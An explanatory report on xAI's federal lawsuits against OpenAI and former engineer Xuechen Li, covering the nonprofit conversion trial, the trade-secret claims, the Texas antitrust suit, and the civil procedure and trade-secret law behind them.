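# xAI's lawsuits against OpenAI: the for-profit conversion and the trade-secret claims

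## The companies, the lawsuits and the legal terms

xAI is the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, and the maker of the chatbot Grok. OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found eight years earlier, makes ChatGPT. Between November 2024 and September 2025 xAI became a plaintiff in four federal lawsuits. Three of them name OpenAI as a defendant: one over its change from a nonprofit into a largely commercial business, one over trade secrets, and one over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. In the fourth, xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its former engineers. By early December 2026 one federal judge had rejected Musk's central claims about the nonprofit and another had dismissed the trade-secret suit against OpenAI. The iPhone case was heading for a jury trial in March 2027.

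### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, an organization with no shareholders to receive its profits. According to Time (2026), Musk worried that Google would develop powerful AI systems and that other billionaires would control them. Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and in February 2016 Musk wrote to Altman that DeepMind was "causing me extreme mental stress." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes that email and OpenAI's incorporation papers, under which OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and its technology was to benefit the public.

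Accounts differ on how much Musk donated. The press usually reports $38 million, as in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presides over the conversion suit, put his undisputed donations at more than $44 million in her 2025 order.

By 2017 the founders had concluded they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control of it and the others would not agree, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussed a structure for six weeks in August and September 2017 without agreeing on one. In September Musk wrote to the others that they should either leave and do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit," and that he would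 stop funding them until they committed to staying. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The two sides still dispute what Musk wanted in those weeks. Musk left in February 2018.

OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 under an arrangement it called "capped-profit". Investors' returns were capped, for the first investors at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023.

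In a second restructuring in October 2025, the for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which has ordinary shareholders but whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. The restructuring removed the caps on returns. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control through its power to appoint the company's directors, and received a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's. OpenAI had earlier planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after outside objections and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The extent of the nonprofit's remaining control is open to doubt. In May 2026 the two boards had the same members except for one person, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

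"Conversion" is therefore a loose word for what happened, because the nonprofit still exists and never became a company. Musk complains that its people, technology and value passed to a business that makes money for investors and insiders. He sued before the 2025 restructuring and asked for an order to stop it, among other things.

### xAI, X and SpaceX

Musk started xAI in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation. By March 2025 it had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from investors who had also backed OpenAI.

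According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI acquired the parent company of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that the SpaceX deal valued xAI at $250 billion. In May 2026 Musk said that xAI would no longer be a separate company.

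The business that Musk founded in 2023 appears under several names. The plaintiff in the 2025 court papers is X.AI Corp. Reports from the autumn of 2026 mostly call it SpaceXAI, and some call it "SpaceX."

### The four federal cases

Musk first sued OpenAI in California state court in San Francisco in February 2024. He withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court on August 5. On November 14, 2024, he amended the complaint to add xAI and former OpenAI employee Shivon Zilis as plaintiffs, and Microsoft and others as defendants. The three other suits followed in 2025, within about five weeks of each other.

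| Case | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Court and judge | Filed | Main claim | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion suit | Musk; from November 2024 also xAI and Zilis | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman, Microsoft and others | Northern District of California (Oakland); Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers | August 5, 2024 | OpenAI's leaders turned a charity to private profit | Judge dismissed Musk's charity claims on May 18, 2026, and he announced an appeal; other claims and counterclaims were still open that month |
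| Li suit | xAI | Xuechen Li | Northern District of California (San Francisco); Rita Lin | August 2025 | Li took xAI's trade secrets | Open in September 2025, when xAI sued OpenAI separately |
| OpenAI trade-secret suit | xAI | OpenAI | Northern District of California (San Francisco); Rita Lin | September 24, 2025 | OpenAI obtained xAI's secrets by hiring its staff | Judge dismissed it without leave to amend on June 15, 2026; xAI gave notice of appeal in July |
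| Texas antitrust suit | X Corp. and xAI | OpenAI; Apple until September 2026 | Northern District of Texas (Fort Worth); Mark Pittman | August 2025 | Apple and OpenAI conspired to monopolize markets for smartphones and AI chatbots | Apple settled in September 2026; jury trial against OpenAI due in March 2027 |

MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) dates the notice of appeal in the OpenAI trade-secret suit to July 13, 2026. The trial date for the Texas suit comes from 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report of November 26 that draws on Reuters.

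### Which claims were Musk's and which were xAI's

Musk and xAI are legally separate parties, though press reports often treat them as one. The plaintiffs' lawyer confirmed this in the conversion suit, telling Gonzalez Rogers that they did not mean to argue that Musk was xAI's "alter ego" (legally the same person). An injury to xAI is therefore not automatically an injury to Musk, and a promise made to Musk in 2015 was not made to xAI, which did not yet exist.

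The amended complaint in the conversion suit contained twenty-six claims. Musk brought the charity claims as the donor. He alleged that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning property given for a stated charitable purpose that its holders must use for that purpose. He also brought the related claim of unjust enrichment, which alleged that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had profited from the breach of that trust and should give up the gains. He brought a further claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted them.

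Musk and Zilis also brought some claims "derivatively," meaning that they were trying to enforce OpenAI's own rights against the people running it. One example was a self-dealing claim under California's nonprofit corporation law. xAI had no part in that claim.

xAI's place was on the competition side. The main competition claim was that OpenAI and Microsoft had pressed investors not to put money into rival AI companies. Musk and xAI brought it together, but since March 2025 it has been xAI's alone, because the judge found that Musk had shown no injury of his own from it. A month later she put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely, as Atkins (2025), in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*, reported.

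The spring 2026 trial covered only three claims: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting by Microsoft. The "all claims" in Michigan Public's headline refers only to those three. Musk lost that trial, but xAI's competition claims were not before the jury.

The trade-secret suits, by contrast, concern alleged secrets that belonged to xAI, and Musk is not a plaintiff in either. The plaintiffs in the Texas suit are also companies, xAI and X Corp., which runs the social network X.

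### How a federal civil case proceeds

A civil case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges facts and makes legal claims based on them. News stories about new lawsuits often rely almost entirely on the complaint, which gives only the plaintiff's account. The defendant can answer the complaint and add counterclaims, as OpenAI did against Musk in April 2025, or file a motion to dismiss.

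On a motion to dismiss, the judge takes the facts alleged in the complaint as true, without hearing witnesses or weighing evidence, and decides whether they support a plausible claim. The Supreme Court set this test in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). The alleged facts must allow a reasonable inference that the defendant broke the law; a bare possibility is not enough. The judge does not have to accept the plaintiff's conclusions. For example, if a bakery sues a competitor and alleges that the bakery's head baker photographed the recipe book in May and went to work for the competitor in June, the judge must assume that both things happened. She need not assume that the competitor "therefore stole the recipes," and will look for further facts that support that conclusion.

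A ruling on a motion to dismiss, whichever side wins, doesn't decide whether the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. News reports sometimes miss this distinction. A photo caption in The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) says the judge ruled that xAI "failed to prove" its case, although a plaintiff doesn't have to prove anything at that stage. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* is more exact in saying that xAI had failed to "plausibly allege" it.

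A judge who dismisses a complaint often grants leave to amend, which is permission to file a corrected version with more facts or a different legal theory. If she dismisses without leave to amend, the case is over in her court and the plaintiff can only appeal.

A plaintiff can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the defendant from doing something while the case continues. The plaintiff must present evidence that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer harm that money cannot later repair, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favor the order. Courts rarely grant these injunctions. A claim that fails this test can still go to trial, as Musk's charitable trust claim did the year after a court denied his request in the spring.

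Claims that survive a motion to dismiss move to discovery, the evidence-gathering stage, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. Discovery is usually the longest and most expensive part of a case, and the most intrusive for companies that guard their technology. A plaintiff whose complaint is dismissed before then normally never sees the other side's files. After discovery, either party can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by arguing that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts.

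A jury usually decides the facts at trial. The parties have no right to a jury for some claims, including claims to enforce a trust, which English and American courts have traditionally left to judges. In those cases, the judge may call an advisory jury, which hears the evidence and returns a verdict to guide the judge, who makes the decision. Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury in the conversion suit. She also split the trial into two phases, the first on liability (whether the defendants had done wrong) and the second on remedies (what they would have to pay or undo).

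A defendant can also win by showing that the plaintiff sued too late, without any finding on whether the defendant did wrong. The statute of limitations sets the deadline for bringing a claim, and the clock generally starts when the plaintiff knew or should have known of the harm. The limit for Musk's charitable trust claim was three years, so the claim was too late if he knew or should have known of the harm before August 5, 2021, three years before he filed in federal court.

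The loser can appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the court of appeals in San Francisco that covers California's federal courts. A panel of three judges normally decides the appeal from the existing record, without hearing new witnesses. If the case ended on a motion to dismiss, the panel applies the plausibility test to the complaint afresh. If the case went to trial, the panel overturns findings of fact only for clear error. That difference matters for Musk because when he should have known is largely a question of fact. An appeal ordinarily has to wait until the trial court has resolved every claim. After the verdict, Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, said he would ask permission to appeal without waiting for the claims still on hold, according to Local News Matters.

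### Trade secrets and misappropriation

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Source code, training methods and customer lists can all qualify. Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration, but it loses protection once the information becomes public. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) has allowed owners to sue in federal court. A court can order the return of the material and award damages. It can also make a plaintiff who brought the claim in bad faith pay the defendant's legal fees.

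A trade-secret claim requires the owner to show misappropriation, which means wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using the secret. Wrongful ways to acquire a secret include theft, bribery and persuading someone to break a duty of confidence. It is lawful to discover the same information independently or by taking apart a product bought on the open market.

An employee who copies confidential files before leaving a company knows where they came from, but the new employer may not. The new employer is liable under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) only if it acquired, disclosed or used the secret itself and knew, or had reason to know, that the secret had been improperly obtained.

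This distinction is especially important in California, where the law voids most agreements that would keep employees from joining a competitor. An AI company there generally cannot stop its engineers from leaving for a rival, however much they know. Under the DTSA, a judge also may not bar someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows.

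## The suit over OpenAI's for-profit conversion and xAI's part in it

In his original complaint of August 2024, Musk made a charity donor's claims against OpenAI. xAI joined the case with the amended complaint of November 14, 2024, which added a business competitor's claims. The *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) has 107 pages and 26 claims. The original had 83 pages and 15 claims, according to Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024).

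The new version of the complaint added xAI and Zilis as plaintiffs, and Microsoft, Reid Hoffman, Deannah Templeton and Rob Bonta as defendants. Hoffman had sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft. Templeton, a longtime Microsoft employee, had been a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. The plaintiffs did not accuse Bonta, California's attorney general, of wrongdoing. They named him because their self-dealing claim required his participation and he had not agreed to join as a plaintiff.

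### What xAI alleged

xAI said it was suing to keep competition in generative AI healthy. It alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft were trying to starve it of money. According to a paragraph of the complaint quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk adds Microsoft to suit against Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2024), Altman let investors into OpenAI's October 2024 funding round only if they agreed not to invest in its competitors. The complaint made this allegation "on information and belief," the usual formula for something that plaintiffs suspect but cannot yet show first-hand.

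The plaintiffs also objected to the overlap between the two boards. The Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law, bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, because competitors could use the connection to coordinate or share sensitive information. In other competition claims, the plaintiffs accused OpenAI and Microsoft of monopolizing generative AI, merging in all but name, and false advertising.

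### The judge refuses an injunction

The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction against agreements not to fund competitors, board overlaps, the conversion itself, and business deals between OpenAI and companies in which the defendants had a financial interest. On March 4, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied all four requests.

On the funding claim, xAI had to show an agreement. It called the alleged pressure on investors a group boycott, in which competitors band together to cut another company off from something it needs. Such a boycott is automatically illegal only if companies at the same level of the market have agreed to it. xAI offered three newspaper articles as evidence, but Gonzalez Rogers gave them little weight because they were hearsay and barely mentioned Microsoft. xAI's chief financial officer also declared that one venture capital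 investor had refused to back the company because of OpenAI's condition. xAI filed that declaration too late, and it too was second-hand, as no investor gave evidence directly.

Altman denied the allegation under oath. He said OpenAI had told certain investors that they would lose access to its confidential information if they made non-passive investments in a competitor. That condition is much milder, since an investor could fund both companies and lose only that access. Gonzalez Rogers did not decide which version was true. She found that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, or that it faced irreparable harm, given that it had raised more than $11 billion.

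The judge dismissed the board-overlap claim in full. Hoffman had left OpenAI's board in March 2023, and Templeton had given up her observer's seat in July 2024, months before the plaintiffs first raised the issue. Because no overlap remained, the plaintiffs had no standing to ask for an order to stop it. The judge also dismissed the self-dealing claim, because Musk and Zilis no longer held any position at OpenAI that would let them bring it.

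She treated the conversion more seriously. Musk had emails about OpenAI's charitable aims but no contract or gift document setting out terms, and she called his chances on the charitable trust claim "a toss-up." In February 2025, a group of buyers led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, which she thought undermined his argument that a transfer would do irreparable harm. Still, she thought the public would suffer if a conversion turned out to be unlawful, and she offered an early trial on that question alone. She warned that the whole case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028.

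In April 2025 the judge therefore split the suit into two phases, taking the charity and related claims first and putting the competition claims on hold. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on May 22, removed the dismissed claims and changed only those she had allowed the plaintiffs to revise.

### The charity claims and the evidence

To prove a breach of charitable trust, Musk had to show that he had given property for a specific charitable purpose, intending to create a trust, and that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had departed from that purpose. He said he gave his money on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source.

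To prove unjust enrichment, Musk had to show that the defendants had received a benefit and unfairly kept it at his expense. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that his lawyers pointed to Brockman's stake in the for-profit, worth about $30 billion. The claim against Microsoft required proof that it actually knew of the breach, rather than only suspecting it, and gave substantial help.

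Some of Musk's best evidence about the terms of his gifts dated from 2015. When Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that they had to discuss governance first, because he did not want to fund something that later went in the wrong direction. Weeks afterward, Altman described his plan as a "pure play" nonprofit.

The most damaging documents were Brockman's private notes, which Gonzalez Rogers (2026) quoted at length in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, he wrote that they could not say so, and that if they became a "b-corp" (a for-profit benefit corporation) three months later, "then it was a lie." He also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert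 without Musk. The notes are strong evidence that Brockman's private views differed from what he told Musk, but weaker evidence of a trust, because most of Musk's money had already arrived by then and the notes do not describe the terms on which Musk gave it.

OpenAI (2025) asked the judge that October to rule for it without a trial. It argued that Musk had donated to a nonprofit for its general purposes, which does not create a trust, and that a donor had no right to enforce one anyway. Musk had also given through intermediaries, mostly donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose sponsor legally owns the donated money but lets the donor recommend where it goes. OpenAI also pointed out that Musk himself had proposed attaching the organization to his car company, Tesla, as a "cash cow."

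Gonzalez Rogers rejected the request on January 15, 2026. She held that California law lets donors enforce the terms of their gifts, relying on a 2005 case in which a foundation sued the University of California, Los Angeles over a professorship the foundation had endowed. Giving through intermediary funds did not change this, she reasoned, because the funds had passed on Musk's money as he advised. She also held that a purpose can be specific enough for a trust even if it matches what the charity already does, as with a gift to a hospital for medical research. The parties disputed whether Musk had attached his two terms to his gifts. Because she had to read the evidence in his favor at that stage, that question had to go to trial.

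The judge also found enough evidence against Microsoft. In 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he could not imagine OpenAI's big donors had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back." She dismissed two other claims against Microsoft. Musk's fraud claims against OpenAI survived her ruling but did not go to the jury.

Her January 2026 order also puts Musk's donations at about $38 million, including quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million in office rent. Some reports, including The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, still use the $44 million from her earlier order. The lower figure is better because it comes from the evidence gathered for trial.

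### The deadlines

The defendants had another answer, which did not depend on whether a trust existed: Musk had sued too late. The deadlines run backward from the day he sued each defendant. FindLaw gives the limits as three years for the charitable trust claim and two years for unjust enrichment. If the claim against Microsoft also had a three-year limit, counted from the day Musk added the company to the suit, the cut-off dates were these:

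| Claim | Filed | Limit | Cut-off | What Musk could have learned only after that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | August 5, 2024 | 3 years | August 5, 2021 | That OpenAI had abandoned the purpose of his gifts |
| Unjust enrichment | August 5, 2024 | 2 years | August 5, 2022 | That the defendants were unfairly keeping a benefit at his expense |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | November 14, 2024 | 3 years | November 14, 2021 | That Microsoft had knowingly helped with the breach |

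The cut-offs applied equally to what Musk should have known by then.

The record included many events from before August 2021. Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled." Altman sent him a draft term sheet for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, but after the news came out he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment in July 2019. In September 2020, the month of his last payment, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft."

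Musk replied that the change had happened gradually and that OpenAI had hidden how far it went. In a March 2019 message, Altman told him that investors "should never expect a profit." But according to the January 2026 order, the cap on profits was above $250 billion, and OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about either.

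Musk said he understood what had happened only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. He dated the investment to late 2022, while court papers put it in January 2023. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk said the deal removed OpenAI's profit caps. The caps formally remained. Microsoft was entitled to up to $60 billion at first, and that limit would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025.

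A discovery in late 2022 or early 2023 would have met all three deadlines. The dispute was therefore about whether Musk had learned something essential from the big Microsoft deal that he could not have worked out from the earlier deals. His 2020 comment made it hard to argue that he had.

### The verdict

The trial began on April 27, 2026. On May 18 the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found for the defendants. According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, they answered "yes" on the verdict form when asked whether the statute of limitations barred the charitable trust claim, and again for the unjust enrichment claim. The form's instructions were then to skip the remaining questions, including those about Microsoft, so the Daily Journal is wrong to say that the jury also found the claim against Microsoft too late. The judge dismissed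 that claim herself, along with the other two.

The judge accepted the advisory verdict at once, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. This was consistent with her refusal to end the case in January, when she had to ask whether any reasonable reading of the evidence favored Musk, whereas the jury could decide which account it believed. The verdict form did not give the jurors' reasons, so nobody can say which event they thought had started the limitations period. FindLaw reported that they had concluded Musk knew before 2021, but the verdict does not establish that, because it was enough for them to find that he should have known before each cut-off date.

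The court was already hearing testimony on remedies when the verdict arrived. Musk's expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had been testifying for an hour that $134 billion of OpenAI's value came from Musk's donations. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) and other press reports put the sum sought at $150 billion, without explaining the higher figure. Musk wanted the money to go to the charity. He also asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and remove Altman and Brockman. He had changed his demands shortly before trial, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026) reported OpenAI's complaint about the change.

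Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached it. Musk said he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, replied that the decision was "a substantive one" and that Musk had held the claims back to use against a competitor.

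Musk is right that the verdict does not clear OpenAI, but the deadline was a substantive question. To decide it, the jury had to judge what he knew, or should have known, years before he sued, and it rejected his account. The jury made no finding on Savitt's claim about Musk's motive.

### xAI at the trial, and OpenAI's counterclaims

OpenAI's lawyers cited xAI to explain why Musk sued in 2024 and not in 2019. They said he had demanded control, left when the others refused, and sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor. Before the trial, OpenAI called him "a frustrated commercial competitor," according to China Daily (2026). It also raised a defense of "unclean hands," which can defeat a claim if the plaintiff has behaved badly in the same matter. It accused Musk of hiring away OpenAI employees to build a rival. The jury never reached that defense. Gonzalez Rogers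 called the trial "a gigantic irony," since Musk was warning about OpenAI's for-profit structure while building a for-profit AI company.

In testimony on April 30, Musk seemed to concede that xAI had "partly" used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own, and suggested that every AI company learns from its rivals this way. Ostrovsky (2026), in *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles*, found no indication that other leading Western laboratories did so. The article also reported that more than 50 employees had left xAI after SpaceX bought it and that downloads of Grok had fallen 60 percent since January. Those figures come from outside the courtroom and do not bear on whether Musk's claims were sound.

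OpenAI extended its argument about rivalry in its counterclaims, which allege unfair competition and interference with its prospective business relationships. They accuse Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign" against the company, and Gonzalez Rogers found them legally sufficient to proceed, as PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed* reported. She assigned them to the second phase with the competition claims, so the spring jury did not consider them, and they were still undecided after the verdict.

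### After the verdict

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports only that announcement, although its headline suggests he had already appealed. A 凤凰网 report of November 26, 2026, on the Texas antitrust suit recalls his May defeat but does not mention an appeal. The claims still pending in Oakland are also an obstacle to an ordinary appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that any appeal would be difficult because the verdict rested on a question of fact.

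The antitrust claims became active again in the summer of 2026. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported on July 1 that Gonzalez Rogers had appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust and other remaining claims. On July 10, Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, wrote that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims. The order did not decide those claims, which were still unresolved in July 2026.

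Reports usually call these Musk's claims, but xAI was still a listed plaintiff when the verdict came. To win its claim about pressure on investors, xAI will need the evidence it lacked in 2025, such as an investor's testimony and proof that Microsoft and OpenAI had an agreement. The monopoly claims face a further difficulty because Gonzalez Rogers said she had learned from the trial that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*).

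### The Texas antitrust suit

xAI's other competition case against OpenAI is closer to a trial. X Corp. and xAI allege that Apple's agreement to build ChatGPT into the iPhone was part of a conspiracy to monopolize the market for AI chatbots. Judge Mark Pittman originally scheduled the trial for October 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025). Apple settled in mid-September 2026 on undisclosed terms. OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see them, arguing that they might undermine the case against it, as Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reported. Pittman refused within days, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). As of late November 2026, OpenAI was due to face a jury in Fort Worth alone in March 2027, with Gary Bornstein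 of the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore leading its defense.

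## The trade-secret suit against Xuechen Li

In August 2025, the same month it sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in San Francisco, alleging that he copied files days before he resigned. OpenAI is not a defendant, but xAI repeatedly names it as a competitor that could benefit from the files.

Most of the public account comes from xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on August 28. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), and the case was still pending in June 2026.

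### What xAI alleges

Li joined xAI on February 26, 2024, as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He received a doctorate in computer science from Stanford the same year. According to xAI, he helped develop and train Grok and worked on components across all of the company's technology. On his first day he signed an agreement to keep xAI's confidential information secret and to return or delete it when he left.

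In the summer of 2025 Li sold about $7 million of his xAI stock. xAI arranged both sales, one for more than $4.7 million and the other for $2.2 million. It says Li persuaded it to arrange the second, and that it agreed because it wanted to keep him. He received the money from that sale on July 25. xAI alleges that on the same day he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. It says he renamed and compressed the files first, and deleted his browser history and system logs to hide what he had done. He resigned on July 28. On August 1, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all company documents. xAI uses the timing of the stock sales to suggest that Li waited for his money before taking the files, though it does not claim that the sales were improper.

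xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs from software that detects data leaving the company. Its complaint has little detail about the files, which it says included "cutting-edge AI technologies" better than those in ChatGPT. By the first hearing, on September 2, the accusation was that Li had stolen xAI's "entire code base," as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported. That phrase does not appear in the complaint.

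xAI also says that Li had accepted a job at OpenAI before he resigned, with a start date of August 19. It is less clear whether he had accepted it before July 25. Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reported, citing the lawsuit, that he took the secrets after accepting the job, but xAI's complaint gives no date for his acceptance. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its answer to xAI's separate suit that a recruiter sent Li a link to information about pay and benefits on July 24, and a link to the offer itself a few days later. If so, the written offer probably came after the alleged copying.

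### The alleged admission

xAI emailed Li the day it discovered the copying and demanded the files. He hired a criminal defense lawyer and met with xAI at its lawyers' offices on August 14 and 15. xAI alleges that Li, with his lawyer present, admitted that he had intentionally taken files and covered his tracks, and that he put this in a handwritten statement.

Li's statement is the strongest evidence that xAI has described, since he had legal advice when he made it. But xAI summarizes the statement without quoting it, and its summaries differ. xAI writes in one paragraph of the complaint that Li admitted to misappropriating trade secrets, and in a more detailed one that he admitted to taking files, deleting logs, and renaming and compressing the files. Li could admit to all of the latter without conceding that any file contained a trade secret. xAI also calls the meetings "negotiations,"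 which may give Li's lawyers an argument for keeping the statement out of a trial, because federal evidence rules generally bar a party from using what someone said in settlement talks to prove the disputed claim.

The talks continued over the weekend. As a sign of good faith, Li let xAI hold two of his laptops and his phone, but not search them. On August 18 he signed an authorization for forensic experts to copy and search his devices and accounts. xAI says he defeated the authorization's purpose by leaving out the password for the most important account, the one to which he had uploaded the files. He had changed that password on August 11, after receiving the demand letter. xAI also found accounts that he had not listed. According to xAI, Li's lawyer replied that Li did not remember the password or the other accounts. xAI sued on August 28.

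### The five claims

| Claim | What xAI must prove | What it alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the confidentiality agreement | A valid contract, a breach and resulting harm | Li copied confidential files and did not return or delete them |
| Breach of the termination certificate | The same, for the document Li signed on August 1 | Li kept files that he had certified he had returned |
| Misappropriation under the DTSA | xAI owned a trade secret, and Li wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used it | Li took secrets relating to Grok through theft, misrepresentation and breach of his duty of secrecy |
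| Violation of California's computer data access law | Li knowingly accessed a computer and took, copied or used data without permission | Li uploaded xAI's data to his own storage |
| Fraud | Li knowingly made a false statement to deceive xAI, which reasonably relied on it and suffered harm | The certificate led xAI to let Li leave without an investigation |

xAI can win the trade-secret claim by showing that Li acquired its secrets wrongfully, without having to show that he gave anything to OpenAI. xAI had given him access to its files for his work, so the question is whether he broke his duty of secrecy by copying them to his own storage.

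xAI must also identify its secrets precisely. In *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that a trade-secret plaintiff has to describe its secrets with enough particularity to separate them from general knowledge in the field. A phrase like "cutting-edge AI technologies" would not be enough at trial.

xAI must also show that it took reasonable steps to protect the information. It cites staff training, background checks, disk encryption and a written security policy. OpenAI accuses xAI of a "casual attitude" toward confidential information, saying that it had employees use personal messaging apps for work and in some cases kept sending information to their devices after they left. Li could make the same argument. But the law requires only reasonable precautions, and xAI's software recorded the alleged copying.

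The contract claims are easier for xAI to win because they do not require proof that any of the files held a trade secret. Li's agreement covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. The computer-access claim does not depend on trade secrets either. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) that the California law behind that claim can apply to people who had permission to use the computer but not to take the data.

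The fraud claim looks weaker. xAI discovered the copying ten days after Li signed the certificate, so it would have to show what harm it suffered by trusting him during that time. Li may also be able to use an argument from OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), which contends that California's trade-secret statute displaces other state-law claims based on the same misappropriation. That argument could threaten the fraud and computer-access claims, but the statute expressly preserves contract claims.

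xAI asked for a jury trial, compensation, triple and punitive damages, and its legal fees. Measuring its loss would be difficult without evidence that anyone used the files. The company itself says that the full extent of the harm "may be impossible to assess," which helps its case for an injunction more than its case for damages.

### The restraining order

xAI also asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that protects a plaintiff until the judge can consider a preliminary injunction. Judge Rita Lin granted one on September 2, 2025, five days after xAI sued. Li's lawyer had conceded at that day's hearing that she would issue an order of some kind, Bloomberg Law reported.

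The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his personal devices, online accounts and passwords within three business days. xAI's side then had up to 14 days to search the devices and accounts and delete any confidential information. Li also had to return any xAI information he had on paper, list everywhere he had kept such information, and help reset any passwords he had forgotten. Within seven days he had to produce documents and answer written questions under oath, and within ten he had to testify under oath at a pretrial deposition.

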